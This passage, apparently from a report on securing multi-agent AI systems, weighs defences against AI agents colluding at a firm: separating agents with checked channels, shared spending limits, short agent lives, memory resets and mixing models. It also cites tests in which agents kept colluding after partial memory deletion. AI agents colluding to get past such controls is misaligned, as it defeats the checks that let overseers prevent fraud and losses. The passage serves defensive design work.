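Joint limits extend this by applying the forbidden combinations to every group of agents linked by an unchecked channel. If the advisory firm's six agents share an open folder, the group breaks all three rules in the earlier table. The firm could instead split them into three groups with no unchecked channel between them: the reader of Oil A's files with the payment preparer, the reader of Oil B's files with the approver, and the browser with the sender. None of these groups holds a forbidden combination, so the agents within each can collude without completing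 one. But every voucher and every outgoing message then has to pass a check on its way from one group to another. A shared spending limit likewise caps the total loss, even if every agent independently makes the same bad purchase.

Short lives suit agents that do many separate tasks, such as reviewing payments, because each review can start from the original documents. They are a poor fit for a long investigation. A partial reset keeps some of the agent's experience but may also preserve the collusion. In Cahyono's tests, deleting one part of the memory did not stop collusion in eight of nine cases.

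Running agents on different models is the most expensive defence, and its effectiveness is the hardest to judge in advance. It makes most sense for a second reviewer on the largest payments, where the firm can plant fraudulent requests and measure whether the new model catches those the old one misses. It does not protect a secret that either model could leak alone.
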